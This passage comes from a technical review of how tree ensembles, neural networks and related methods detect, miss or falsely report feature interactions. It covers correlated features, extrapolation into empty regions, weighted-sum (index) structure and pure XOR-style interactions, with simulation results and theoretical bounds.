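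The saving grows with the complexity of the parts. Tan and colleagues use a function that adds 1 if x₁ is positive and another 1 if x₂ and x₃ are both positive. Separate trees need one split for the first part and two for the second. A single tree needs at least five, because it must repeat the second part in both branches of the first. In general, when the parts use separate features, multiplying the separate trees' leaf counts gives roughly the number of leaves a single tree needs. Each copy of a repeated part is fitted to fewer rows, so its estimates and choice of splits are less reliable.

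Tan and colleagues prove that FIGS keeps additive parts separate if the sample is infinite and the parts depend on independent groups of features. Each tree then uses features from only one group, so the model has no false interactions between groups. The theorem does not cover finite samples, where noise can still make a false split look best.

FIGS is also slower than growing a single tree. In the worst case, its running time grows with the square of the number of splits, while a single tree's grows linearly. FIGS also overfits when it makes many splits. On a data set of 768 patients, it predicted diabetes very well with fewer than ten splits but began to get worse as it added more. Averaging 100 FIGS models corrects the overfitting and predicts about as well as a random forest or XGBoost, but a person can no longer read the resulting model.

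Chi imposes a stricter order in a related method, Collaborative Trees. The user sets the number of trees, and the algorithm must split the root of every tree before it splits any node below. Most main effects therefore enter the model before interactions are possible. For independent yes-or-no features, Chi's analysis shows that finding all the main effects first is crucial for learning the interactions correctly.

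Tan and colleagues warn that using random forests to discover interactions may produce many false ones, because single trees cannot keep additive parts separate. They suggest that FIGS might do better, but leave this question to future work.

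## False interactions from correlated features and empty regions

Correlated features can cause false interactions in two more ways. First, if two features are nearly equal throughout the data, an additive function and a function with an interaction can make almost the same predictions. A learning algorithm may produce either, so the fitted model itself can contain a false interaction. Second, some combinations of feature values may not occur in the data. An interaction score computed from predictions at those combinations depends on how the model extrapolates, and can be high even if the model is accurate on every real row.

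### When two formulas fit equally well

Suppose the target function is x₁² and x₂ is a near copy of x₁. Since

x₁² = 2x₁x₂ − x₂² + (x₁ − x₂)²,

a model that returns 2x₁x₂ − x₂² differs from the target only by (x₁ − x₂)². If both features are normally distributed with variance 1, the variance of this difference is 4% of the target's variance at a correlation of 0.9, and 0.04% at 0.99. Yet the target is additive and the model is not. On a grid that treats the features as independent, the model has an interaction energy of 4 and an H² of 2/3.

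Friedman and Popescu describe the same problem for any curved main effect. A model can reproduce the curve with x₁ alone or with interactions involving features highly correlated with x₁. Accuracy on new data does little to distinguish the two forms. At a correlation of 0.99 and a noise variance of 1, the wrong formula in the example, adjusted by a constant, would raise the mean squared error only from 1 to 1.0008.

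Experiments by Gao and Sun suggest how often this happens. They used additive target functions with 10, 30 or 50 features. In one design, all features were independent. In another, two relevant features had noisy copies that correlated with them at 0.9. For each run, they trained two models on separate rows and looked for interactions that both models shared. When they ignored interactions below 1% of the spread of the predictions, XGBoost had at least one false pair in 15–25% of runs with independent features and 40–50% of runs with copies. Neural networks had at least one in 5–25% of runs with independent features and 70–90% of runs with copies. The main effects also differed between the designs, so correlation may not explain the whole increase. When they raised the cutoff to 2%, false pairs appeared in 5% of runs with copies for XGBoost and 10–20% for the networks.

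### A bonus for splitting again on the same feature

Friedman and Popescu's remedy changes how trees choose their splits. At each node, a tree algorithm normally estimates the improvement Zⱼ from splitting on each feature j, and picks the feature with the largest value. They instead pick the feature with the largest value of

κⱼ · Zⱼ,

where κⱼ equals a constant κ > 1 if the path from the root to this node already contains a split on feature j, and 1 if it does not.

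Suppose a branch has already split on x₁. Splitting on x₁ again would improve the fit by 10, and splitting on its near copy x₂ would improve it by 10.3. Without the bonus, the tree would split on x₂, and the two features would share a path. With κ = 1.1, x₁ scores 11 and the tree uses it again. In another branch, splitting on a feature x₃ that truly interacts with x₁ might improve the fit by 14, compared with 10 for x₁. The tree would still choose x₃ at κ = 1.1, but at κ = 1.5 it would choose x₁, which would score 15.

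The bonus must therefore be large enough to discourage false interactions without blocking real ones. Friedman and Popescu recommend the largest κ that does not make predictions worse on held-out rows or in cross-validation. This rule preserves real interactions only if losing them would noticeably increase the error. A real interaction between two nearly identical features could disappear with almost no increase in error, so the rule in effect favors the additive explanation when both explanations fit the data about equally well.

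A near copy can still split branches that do not use x₁, and it can appear in other trees, where it creates no interaction with x₁. The remedy applies only to tree-based models, and Friedman and Popescu acknowledge that it works less well against dependence other than collinearity. Their artificial example has independent features, so it does not test the remedy.

### Predictions where there are no data

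A gap in the data can raise an interaction score even when the two features are not strongly correlated. Sorokina and colleagues showed this with the additive function x₁³ + x₂³. They drew both features uniformly between −10 and 10, fitted a RuleFit model, and calculated Friedman and Popescu's interaction estimate, which was 0.0243. They then removed all rows in which both features were positive and repeated the analysis. The estimate more than tripled, to 0.0824, although the target function was the same. The correlation between the features in the remaining rows is only about −0.36.

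The gap affects the result through the partial dependence curves. To compute the partial dependence at x₁ = 8, the procedure sets x₁ to 8 in every row and averages the model's predictions. One-third of the rows have positive x₂, so one-third of those predictions are for points in the empty quadrant.

A single tree that first splits on x₁ at zero shows how such predictions can go wrong. In the branch with positive x₁, no row has a positive x₂, so the tree cannot learn the effect of x₂ above zero, and its prediction stays constant as x₂ rises from 0 to 10. In the other branch, the tree can learn that the same change adds 1,000. The tree therefore contains a strong interaction, but it doesn't affect predictions for rows like those in the data.

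Inglis and colleagues created a similar gap in Friedman's test problem by replacing x₅ with 0.3x₅ + 0.7x₄. The new feature has a correlation of about 0.92 with x₄. It is never below 0.7 when x₄ is 1 and never above 0.3 when x₄ is 0, so two corners of the plane contain no data. Both features have linear effects in the target function, but the random forest's score for the pair indicated a moderate interaction. They had already dropped the denominator of H, which removes most noise pairs but does not correct biased partial dependence curves. They suggest checking such a pair by plotting its joint partial dependence. The plot should mark where the data lie, because it also shows predictions for the empty corners.

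Training a second model on another sample does not always reveal a false interaction in an empty region. Gao and Sun point out that the same algorithm tends to extrapolate in the same way on both samples, so the interaction can appear in both models.

### Weighting by the density of the data

In 2007, Giles Hooker proposed giving low weights to combinations of feature values in regions with little data. His method divides the model into main effects and interactions, as the functional ANOVA does, but weights the combinations by the joint distribution of the features. Heiß and colleagues explain that the division is unique because each pair term must average zero under these weights, as in purification. Anything that main effects could reproduce on the actual data therefore counts as a main effect, and extrapolated predictions have little effect on the result.

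One drawback is that the method takes a lot of work. Sorokina and colleagues explain that it needs predictions on a full grid of values for the features under test and a separate technique to estimate the density of the data. Density estimates become unreliable as the number of features grows.

The weighting can also make real interactions almost disappear. Take the product x₁x₂ of two normally distributed features with variance 1 and correlation ρ. With weights that treat the features as independent, its interaction energy is 1. If the weights follow the joint density, the best additive approximation is a multiple of x₁² + x₂², and the energy that remains is

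(1 − ρ²)² / (1 + ρ²).

At a correlation of 0.9, this is about 0.02. The low value correctly indicates that additive curves would predict almost as well on similar data. But if the product reflects how the outcome arises, an analyst who relies on the weighted score would probably overlook the interaction.

### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects, which Apley and Zhu introduced in 2020, avoid most extrapolation without a density estimate. The calculation for x₁ starts like SAILS, by finding how much each row's prediction changes when x₁ moves from the lower to the upper edge of its interval. It averages these changes within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right:

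ALE₁(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [F(upper edge of k, other features of row i) − F(lower edge of k, other features of row i)].

The outer sum covers the intervals up to the one that contains x, and nₖ is the number of rows in interval k. In the cubic example, all rows with x₁ between 7 and 8 have a negative x₂, so moving them to the edges of that interval keeps them out of the empty quadrant.

The method also reduces the effect of the ambiguity between x₁² and 2x₁x₂ − x₂². The slope of the second formula in x₁ is 2x₂, which would have a standard deviation of 2 if x₂ were independent of x₁. At a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation within a narrow interval of x₁ is only 0.28, so the method shows little of the false interaction.

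*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) compares partial dependence with accumulated local effects on 1,000 rows from a function in which x₁ has a slope of 3 if x₃ is positive and −3 otherwise. Its algorithm, GADGET, repeatedly splits the data so that each feature's effects become as uniform as possible within each part. The correct first split is on x₃. At correlations of up to 0.7 between x₁ and x₃, GADGET chose this split in all 30 runs with either method. At a correlation of 0.9 and with a neural network, it did so in every run with accumulated local effects but in only 70% of runs with partial dependence. With a simpler model that already contained the correct interaction term, partial dependence led to the correct split in 97% of runs even at 0.9. How often partial dependence leads to the wrong split therefore depends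 on how the model behaves outside the data as well as on the correlation.

Estimates of accumulated local effects can be noisier than those of partial dependence because each interval uses only a fraction of the rows. In another experiment by Herbinger and colleagues, with independent features, five regions were enough to describe the effect of x₁. With partial dependence, GADGET typically found five, but with accumulated local effects it typically found seven on XGBoost models and nine on random forests. The extra regions may arise partly because tree predictions change in steps, so within a narrow interval the prediction either jumps or does not change.

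An accumulated local effects curve for one feature averages over rows, so it can hide an interaction, as a partial dependence curve can. Heiß and colleagues note that the two-feature plots are hard to read and that the user must already know which pair to examine. Inglis and colleagues suggest replacing partial dependence with accumulated local effects in the unnormalized H-statistic, which would give a score for ranking pairs.

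Avoiding empty regions is not always desirable either, because someone who plans to use the model on a different population may need to know what it predicts for feature combinations missing from the training data.

### Proxy pairs

Gao and Sun also tested what happens when correlated copies accompany a real interaction. Their target function contained one interaction, x₁x₂, and small main effects. The data also included x₃, a noisy copy of x₁, and x₄, a noisy copy of x₂, each correlated at 0.9 with its original. The possible proxy pairs were therefore x₁ with x₄, x₃ with x₂, and x₃ with x₄. They again kept only pairs that two separately trained models shared, with a strength of at least 2% of the spread of the predictions.

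With XGBoost and 50 features, the procedure returned the true pair and two proxies in 19 of 20 runs. With a neural network, it returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs with 10, 30 or 50 features. The network still produced some proxies, and with 50 features and a minimum strength of 1%, an average of 36% of its list was false.

The boosted trees' behaviour is understandable because x₃ contains much of the information in x₁. Without x₁, the best prediction from x₂ and x₃ would include the interaction term 0.9x₂x₃. Given the exact value of x₁, x₃ is unnecessary, but it may by chance fit slightly better than x₁ when a tree chooses a split from a limited number of rows.

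The proxies had about a seventh of the true pair's strength, and raising the minimum strength to 10% of the spread removed most of them. However, on the benchmark functions F1 to F10, the same minimum also removed 84% of the true interactions that were above 2% of the function's standard deviation. Other tests did no better with the proxies. DIAMOND missed the true pair in 45–80% of runs, and 12–35% of the pairs it reported were false.

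Gao and Sun regard the proxies as real interactions of the fitted model, consistent with their definition of a real interaction, so a test of that model is correct to report them. They still count the proxies as false when they calculate the error rate against the target function.

But the network's results show that a proxy can come from the learner rather than the data, since one algorithm usually reported two proxies and the other usually reported none on the same kind of data. The proxy could also mislead anyone who wanted to intervene, because changing x₃ alone would not affect the response. Gao and Sun expect that requiring different types of model to agree would probably remove the proxies, along with any true interactions that only one type can represent, but they have not tested this.

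### PINT: testing features before pairs

Herbinger and colleagues try to exclude features that only appear to interact before they analyse the interactions in detail. Their procedure, permutation-based interaction detection (PINT), compares the fitted model with models trained on shuffled responses:

1. Shuffle the responses among the rows. This breaks their link to the features but keeps the correlations between the features.
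2. Train the model again on the shuffled data. For each feature, measure how much its effects differ between rows, for example how far apart its centred ICE curves are.
3. Repeat both steps, for instance 100 times.
4. Select a feature if its effects differ more in the original model than in about 95% of the retrained models.

A test of PINT used the noiseless function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁x₂, where x₃ was a noisy copy of x₂ with a correlation of about 0.89, and a fourth feature, x₄, had no effect. A support vector machine, which produces a smooth function here, was fitted to 300 or 500 rows, and the experiment was repeated 30 times. PINT never selected x₃ or x₄, and it selected x₁ and x₂ in all but a few runs, which used accumulated local effects. Friedman's one-against-the-rest statistic was above zero even for x₄, and its values for x₃ were high enough that some cutoffs would have included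 x₃. Without PINT, GADGET made some splits on x₃ for both sample sizes and with every effect measure.

PINT identifies features that interact, but not which of them interact with each other. In this test it selected two features, so only one pair was possible, but a longer selection would need a further method to find the pairs. Herbinger and colleagues describe PINT as a detection procedure and not a formal statistical test, because shuffled responses are only one of many kinds of data without interactions. They prove that its false alarm rate stays within the chosen level if the learner is no more likely to produce false interactions on the real data than on the shuffled data. They expect this condition to hold in most cases, but give an example with strongly dependent features in which it fails because the false effect is easier to learn than the true one.

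Boosted trees could be another exception. They can turn curved main effects into false interactions, as they did in DIAMOND's false pairs on additive data. Shuffling removes the main effects as well, so models fitted to the shuffled responses would miss these false interactions. But the shuffled responses are pure noise and vary as much as the original ones, so models fitted to them may contain other large false interactions. That would make PINT strict, and might explain why it excluded x₃. The test used a smooth learner and no noise, so we can't tell from it which influence is stronger for trees.

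### When correlation hides a real interaction

Correlation can also make a real interaction harder to find. Suppose x₁ interacts with x₂, and x₃ is so similar to x₂ that the model can use either. Sorokina and colleagues explain that partial dependence would then show a weak interaction between x₁ and x₂ and another between x₁ and x₃, although the true interaction is strong. With more features like x₃, the interaction may be split among so many pairs that none stands out.

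Interaction energy scales with the square of the coefficient, so it falls quickly when a model divides an interaction among correlated features. If the target contains x₁x₂ and the model divides it equally among x₂ and nine near copies, each pair with x₁ has a tenth of the original coefficient and a hundredth of the energy. Random forests may be especially prone to dividing interactions this way, because x₂ is often missing from the random subset of features available at a split, and a copy can then take its place.

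Sorokina and colleagues remove redundant features first, because close substitutes can also make their own restricted-model method fail. They leave out one feature at a time and discard it unless the error rises by more than three standard deviations of the full model's error, so every remaining feature matters to the predictions. The increase in error from removing a feature is also an upper limit on the strength of any interaction the method could detect with that feature, because removing the feature restricts the model more than forbidding one of its interactions does.

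This selection can discard real interactions too. On their noiseless test function, Sorokina and colleagues found a strong interaction between x₇ and x₉. When they added noise with half the standard deviation of the signal, the selection kept only five of the ten features. It dropped x₉, so they could no longer test that pair.

The result also depends on the order in which the procedure tries removing features. If two features are almost identical, the procedure may discard whichever it tries first, so a reported pair may include one rather than the other only because of that order. Researchers who want to test a particular feature have to exempt it from removal.

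## Why tree ensembles miss some real interactions

A fitted model can also lack an interaction that the target function has. In tree ensembles, this happens mainly in two situations. If many features act through a weighted sum, the interaction is divided among many pairs, leaving each one weak, and it follows a slanted surface that trees approximate badly. If interacting features have weak main effects or none, a first split on either feature barely improves the fit, so the algorithm is unlikely to choose it.

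### Interactions inside a weighted sum

Suppose a borrower's risk of default depends on the sum of a mortgage, a car loan and a credit card balance, and that the risk rises faster as this total grows. An extra dollar on the car loan then raises the risk more when the mortgage is large, so the two debts interact. The same is true of every other pair.

An additive index model generalizes this example. It is a sum of one-dimensional curves, each applied to a weighted sum of the features, which is called an index:

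f(x) = g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂) + … + g_K(z_K).

Each index z has its own weights and the form b·x = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_p x_p. For a single term g(b·x), a small increase in xⱼ moves the index by bⱼ times as much, so the slope in xⱼ is bⱼ g′(b·x). Differentiating again with respect to xₖ gives

∂²g(b·x) / ∂xⱼ∂xₖ = bⱼ bₖ g″(b·x).

The second derivative g″ is zero only where the curve is straight, so every pair of features with non-zero weights interacts wherever the curve bends. An index of ten such features has 45 interacting pairs.

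Expanding (x₁ + x₂)² gives the interaction term 2x₁x₂, so the mixed derivative is 2 everywhere. Interactions from different indices can cancel, as in (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₂², which is additive.

The function log|b·x| bends mostly near the surface b·x = 0, where it falls to minus infinity. Its mixed derivative, −bⱼbₖ/(b·x)², is 400 times as large at b·x = 0.1 as at b·x = 2. With two equally weighted features, the surface is the diagonal line x₂ = −x₁. The index model in the simulations by Liu and colleagues, which the next section covers, includes a term of this form with ten features.

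In the functional ANOVA, such interactions can be spread over many small terms. The table gives the shares of the total variation for ten independent, normally distributed features with equal weights, scaled so that the index has variance 1.

| | (b·x)² | log\|b·x\| |
|---|---|---|
| One main effect | 1% | 0.4% |
| All ten main effects | 10% | 4% |
| One pair | 2% | 0.8% |
| All 45 pairs | 90% | 37% |
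| Three or more features | 0% | 59% |

Both functions consist almost entirely of interactions, but no pair of features accounts for more than 2% of the variation. The main effects are even weaker, so the features are almost equally good candidates for a tree's first split.

### Why axis-parallel splits follow a slanted surface badly

A standard tree compares one feature at a time with a cutoff, so all its boundaries are parallel to the axes. It can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase.

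Take the unit square and a function that equals 1 on one side of a diagonal and 0 on the other. Divide the square into k vertical columns of equal width, and cut each one horizontally at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. Each column then contains two small triangles with the wrong value. Their combined area is 1/(4k²), so the total error area is 1/(4k). The staircase uses m = 2k rectangles, and in terms of m the error area is

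1/(2m).

Reducing the error area to 1% takes 50 rectangles, while a single slanted cut would remove it completely.

The number of rectangles grows steeply with the number of features. With p features, the surface has p − 1 dimensions, so there are (1/δ)^(p−1) columns with sides of length δ, and each column needs two leaves. The error is proportional to δ, so dividing it by ten multiplies the number of leaves by 10 with two features, by 100 with three, and by a billion with ten. Every leaf needs at least one row of data, so a tree soon runs out of rows.

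A tree with few leaves can also understate an interaction. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the target equal 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1 and 0 otherwise. The target's interaction energy is 1/12, a third of its variance. With unlimited noiseless data, a tree that always takes the best immediate split first cuts x₁ at 0.5, which gives a two-leaf tree with no interaction. It then cuts x₂ at about 0.68 in one branch and 0.32 in the other. The resulting four-leaf tree has an interaction energy of about 0.023, or 28% of the true value. More leaves would bring it closer, but with many features the tree may have to stop at this stage.

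An ensemble does better than a single tree because its trees split at different places, so their sum or average has more, smaller steps. But all the trees are fit to the same rows, and any one path in a tree of depth six can use at most six of the features in a ten-feature index.

*Statistical Advantages of Oblique Randomized Decision Trees and Forests* (O'Reilly, 2024) compares axis-parallel splits, which use one feature at a time, with oblique splits, which use weighted sums of features. It studies Mondrian trees, which choose their splits at random without using the responses and tend to cut the longest sides of a region first. The paper proves that axis-parallel Mondrian trees learn general functions of a weighted sum more slowly than necessary, however often the analyst makes them split on each feature. Oblique Mondrian trees can reach the best possible rate, which depends on how many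 different weighted sums matter, not on the number of features. However, the weights must be accurate enough, and the algorithm does not learn them. The proof also does not apply directly to ordinary forests, which use the responses to choose their splits.

*Convergence Rates of Oblique Regression Trees for Flexible Function Libraries* (Cattaneo, 2022) studies oblique trees that use the responses to choose each weighted sum so that it reduces the squared error. Under suitable conditions, these trees predict about as accurately as neural networks when the target is a sum of curves, each a function of a weighted sum of the features. Fitting them requires a much larger search than fitting ordinary trees, because every split needs a weight for each feature instead of one feature and one cutoff.

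### Networks that compute weighted sums

The first layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of the features. The output of a unit max(0, b·x + c) bends exactly along a slanted surface, so a few units with the same weights and different values of c can follow a curve in b·x. The number of units needed depends on the shape of the curve, not on the number of features in the sum. Training still has to find the right weights, but the network does not have to build the surface from small rectangles, as trees do.

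An ordinary network mixes these sums in later layers, which makes them hard to read. Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, keep them separate. Their network, the xNN, has three parts:

1. A projection layer computes K weighted sums of the features and applies no further function to them.
2. Each sum goes into its own small network, which has one input and one output and learns a curve. The small networks have no connections to each other.
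3. A final unit adds the curves, each multiplied by a weight.

The xNN is an additive index model that an analyst can train like any other network. A penalty on the weights in the first and last parts pushes unnecessary ones towards zero, so each sum contains few features and unneeded curves disappear. Plotting each curve beside its weights then shows the whole model.

With enough curves, such a model can approximate any function, including products. For example,

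x₃x₄ = ¼(x₃ + x₄)² − ¼(x₃ − x₄)².

Vaughan and colleagues tested this on data from

y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂² + 0.5x₃x₄ + 0.3x₅² + noise,

with a sixth feature that had no effect. They gave the network 20 possible curves, and it used five. One was a straight line in x₁, two were parabolas in x₂ and x₅, and the remaining two were parabolas that together represented x₃x₄. The mean squared error on new data was 0.0028, close to the 0.0025 that came from the noise alone.

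Reading interactions from the weights still requires care. Many other choices of weights also express the product as a difference of squares, so the individual curves are not unique. Two features can also share an index without interacting in the model as a whole, because another index can cancel their interaction. An analyst therefore has to combine all the curves that use both features before deciding whether they interact.

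An analyst can also train an xNN on another black-box model's predictions so that it approximates that model. Doing this with a tree ensemble gives a readable description of the ensemble, but it cannot recover an interaction that the ensemble never learned.

### When the score averages the bend away

Even a perfect model of log|b·x| would get low pair scores from partial dependence, because averaging over the other features smooths out the curvature. In the example with ten equal weights, the other eight features contribute a standard deviation of 0.89 to the index b·x, compared with 1 for all ten, so averaging over them smooths the curve across almost its entire range.

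The blurring changes both the size and the sign of the mixed derivative. At b·x = 0.1, the mixed derivative of the function itself is −10. On the partial dependence surface, the infinitely deep trench becomes a shallow bowl, and the mixed derivative at its centre is about +0.13. The sign changes because the function curves downwards on both sides of the trench, while the bowl curves upwards.

A single pair accounts for only 0.8% of the variation of log|b·x| because partial dependence keeps only the part of the interaction that two features can represent on their own, and 59% of the variation involves three or more features at once. With ten features, the pair's remaining interaction is still measurable because its size is about 9% of the function's standard deviation. With around 45 equally weighted features, it would fall below 2%, the minimum that Gao and Sun used in some of their tests.

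The H-statistic has the same weakness because it is built from the same averages. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview with applications to banking, recommends also looking at the two-dimensional partial dependence plot, but for an index, averaging blurs the plot as much as the score. The denominator of H partly compensates for the spreading. For (b·x)² with equal weights, H² is 0.5 for every pair, whatever the number of features, because the main effects shrink along with the interactions.

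A score on an index model can therefore be low either because the ensemble fitted the slanted surface poorly or because averaging removed an interaction that the ensemble had learned well. Centred ICE curves and Shapley interaction values can help distinguish these cases because they retain effects that involve three or more features.

### Pure interactions leave no first split

Tree algorithms miss some interactions even when only two features are relevant. Let x₁ and x₂ each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let the response be their product. The response is 1 if the features agree and −1 if they differ, a pattern called exclusive or (XOR). Neither feature alone affects the average response, so this is a pure interaction.

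A tree with four leaves can represent the product exactly, but the standard algorithm, CART, has difficulty growing it. CART chooses the split that most reduces the squared error. For two-valued features, this is the split on the feature with the largest squared correlation with the response. Splitting on x₁ leaves the average response at zero in both halves, so it doesn't reduce the error. The same is true of x₂ and of every irrelevant feature, so in a finite sample the choice among them depends on noise. x₂ becomes useful only after the tree has split on x₁ by chance, and it then explains the response completely.

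Weighted sums can cause the same problem. If ten features each take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, the square of their sum is 10 plus twice the sum of all pairwise products, so it has 45 interactions and no main effects.

Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, prove how badly this can go. They assume p independent features that are −1 or 1 with equal probability, a target equal to x₁x₂, and a tree that judges each possible split by looking at one feature and the response. For any δ between 0 and 1, if the number of rows n satisfies

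n ≤ 2^(δ(p−1)/2 − 2),

then the tree's expected squared error is at least (1 − δ) times the variance of the target. With 101 features and δ = 0.5, the limit is about 8.4 million rows. Up to that point, the tree is guaranteed to leave at least half of the variation unexplained on average.

The proof follows the path of a single data point down the tree:

1. Remove x₁ from the data. The response is then unrelated to all the remaining features, so the tree chooses them in random order.
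2. A path has on average at most log₂ n + 2 splits. The chance that x₂ is among them is therefore at most (log₂ n + 2)/(p − 1).
3. Remove x₂ instead, and the same limit applies to x₁.
4. The tree grown on the full data makes the same choices as these two trees until one of them selects x₁ or x₂. The chance that its path ever uses either feature is therefore at most 2(log₂ n + 2)/(p − 1).

With 1,000 rows and 101 features, this chance is at most 24%. A path that uses neither feature can't say anything about their product.

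The result holds regardless of when the tree stops growing or how the analyst prunes it. It also extends to forests if the response is bounded, but the guarantee is weaker. On noiseless data with 101 features, the guarantee that a forest leaves half of the variation unexplained holds only up to about 1,450 rows. With 201 features, the limit is again 8.4 million rows. The theorem does not cover boosting, although the same tie between features occurs in the first tree of a boosted model.

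This failure comes from the search for splits, unlike the slow learning of additive functions described in an earlier section, which even perfectly chosen splits would not fix. Tan and colleagues show that an algorithm that could find the best tree of a given depth would need a number of rows that grows only with the logarithm of p. Nobody uses such an algorithm on large problems because there are far too many possible trees. Tan and colleagues also cite a result that a two-layer neural network, trained in small batches, can learn the same product from a number of rows roughly proportional to p.

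### How much main effect a tree needs

Adding a main effect to the target can let a greedy tree find an interaction it would otherwise miss. In x₁ + x₁x₂, the tree splits on x₁ first because of its main effect, and can then detect the effect of x₂ below that split. Tan and colleagues generalize this by writing the target as a sum of products of features. Greedy trees can learn the target efficiently if its terms can be ordered so that each one introduces at most one new feature, a condition called the merged-staircase property. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ satisfies it, but x₁x₂ alone does not, because its only term introduces two features at once. If a target violates the condition, the terms that the tree cannot reach remain mostly unexplained until the number of rows is exponential in p.

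The condition is also almost sufficient, but it can fail when terms happen to cancel. In x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, the terms x₂ and x₁x₂ cancel when x₁ = −1. The function in that branch is then −1 + x₂x₃, which again has no useful first split.

Real interactions are seldom perfectly pure, and they become gradually easier to find as the main effects grow. In αx₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the tree needs the main effect of x₁ to reach the last term. If α is small, the error stays high until the number of rows reaches the order of 1/α². Halving α therefore roughly quadruples the number of rows needed to find the interaction.

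Tree ensembles detect threshold interactions more easily. If the response rises only when x₁ and x₂ both exceed their cutoffs, each feature also has a main effect, because a high x₁ makes the rise more likely. *Provable Boolean Interaction Recovery from Tree Ensemble obtained via Random Forests* proves that, with enough data, the paths of a forest reveal such interactions if the features are independent and no feature belongs to more than one interaction. The number of features available at each split must also be a suitable fraction of the total, because too few make the splits nearly random and too many make the trees too similar to separate interactions from other combinations of features.

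The paper's second condition excludes XOR, a sum of two threshold terms in the same two features, because XOR can also be written with different thresholds, so the interaction has no unique description. Even for a single threshold term, the number of rows a greedy tree needs rises quickly with the number of features that must all be high. For s two-valued features, Tan and colleagues find that a greedy tree needs on the order of 4ˢ rows, up to smaller factors, while the best possible tree needs about 2ˢ.

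Greedy trees can eventually learn pure interactions when every feature has finitely many values. Ferreira (2019), in *Examples of models under which the random forest algorithm performs badly*, points out that a fully grown tree must then split on x₁ and x₂ at some point, because no other splits remain. With unlimited data, its predictions become correct. This does not contradict the lower bound, because reaching that point with 100 two-valued features would take data in about 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. With continuous features, the tree can keep splitting on the other variables indefinitely.

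### Simulations and modified forests

Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, measured the effect on small data sets. One of their target functions was

10(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆,

with independent features uniform between 0 and 1. The first two features have no main effects, and their interaction accounts for about two-thirds of the variation. A second target, −2 sin(πx₁x₂) + 2 sin(πx₂x₃), had slightly correlated features and almost no main effects. A third added strong main effects of x₁, x₂ and x₃ to the second.

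They drew 500 rows with a noise variance of 1, chose each method's settings by cross-validation, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The table gives the mean squared error against the target function. The "Constant" column gives the error from predicting the average response for every row.

| Target | Features | Constant | Random forest | Extremely randomized trees | Random split random forest | Interaction forest |
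|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product plus four main effects | 6 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Two sine interactions | 4 | 2.14 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Two sine interactions | 30 | 2.16 | 1.34 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Sine interactions plus main effects | 30 | 8.06 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

On the first target, a model that learned the four main effects perfectly and ignored the interaction would have an error of 0.69. The ordinary forest's error of 0.51 shows it learned part of the interaction, but far less than the modified forests did. More data helped surprisingly little, and even with a million rows the ordinary forest had a larger error than either the interaction forest or the random split random forest had with 5,000.

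The last two rows of the table give the clearest evidence that forests depend on main effects to find interactions. The target with main effects varies almost four times as much as the one without, yet the forest's error on it is only half as large. The main effects led the forest to split on the right features, and it could then detect the interactions. The modified forests had no clear advantage on this target.

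Each modification changes how the trees choose splits:

- Extremely randomized trees consider only a few randomly chosen cutoffs for each feature. A random split on x₁ can make x₂ useful, but chance alone is not enough when many other features compete.
- Interaction forests, which Hornung and Boulesteix introduced in 2022, draw random pairs of features and consider seven ways of dividing the data with each pair. Two are ordinary splits, four separate one corner of the plane from the rest, and one separates two opposite corners from the other two. The last of these matches an XOR pattern directly.
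- Random split random forests first split at random, then make the best ordinary split in each half. They repeat this with several random splits and keep the one whose four resulting groups fit the data best. The first split can therefore be useless on its own.

The usual way to make a forest more random is to restrict the features available at each split. This helped in some settings, but on the first target the forest did best when every feature was available.

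Theoretical results support looking two splits ahead. Existing proofs that forests learn the target function assume that in every region, some single split removes at least a fixed share of the remaining variation. Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2023) show in *Consistency of Random Forest Type Algorithms under a Probabilistic Impurity Decrease Condition* that (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) + x₃ violates this assumption. After many splits on x₃, the product still varies as much as before, but no single split reduces that variation noticeably. A random split followed by the best second split reduces it often enough that they can prove random split random forests learn this function. They leave open whether ordinary forests fail on it even with unlimited data, since violating the assumption only means that the existing proofs do not apply.

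Ferreira proposes a simpler fix for cases where the analyst can guess the pair. A "two-armed" forest first divides the data by the values of x₁ and x₂, then grows ordinary trees within each group. To find candidates, the analyst compares how important each feature is to the predictions with how often the trees use it. A feature that the trees rarely use, but that matters a lot when they do, may be part of a hidden interaction. This comparison works only if the original forest used the feature often enough for its importance to show.

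The pair search FAST instead avoids the problem by cutting both features at once. It therefore gives an XOR pattern a high score even though neither feature has a main effect.

### Interactions behind main effects in genetic data

Geneticists adopted random forests partly to find interactions that tests of single variants miss. These variants are mostly SNPs, positions in the DNA where people differ in a single letter and can carry zero, one or two copies of the rarer version. Winham, Colby and colleagues (2012), in *SNP interaction detection with Random Forests in high-dimensional genetic data*, tested whether forests find such interactions in simulated data sets of 10 to 1,000 SNPs. They counted a relevant SNP as found if the forest's importance measure ranked it in the top k, where k is the number of relevant SNPs.

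In one simulation, two interacting SNPs together explained about 1% of the variation in a disease. When both had main effects, a random forest usually found them, though less often as the number of SNPs grew. When only one had a main effect, the forest found that one much more often than the other. When neither did, the forest almost never found them if the data had more than ten SNPs, and it predicted the disease no better than random guessing.

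Such weak effects are hard for any method to find, but Winham and colleagues saw the same pattern when they made the effects stronger. In another simulation, a pair of interacting SNPs explained more of the disease in total than two SNPs with only main effects. The forest still found the two non-interacting SNPs more often, because their main effects were larger. With more than ten SNPs, the forest rarely did better than logistic regression on one SNP at a time, which ignores interactions.

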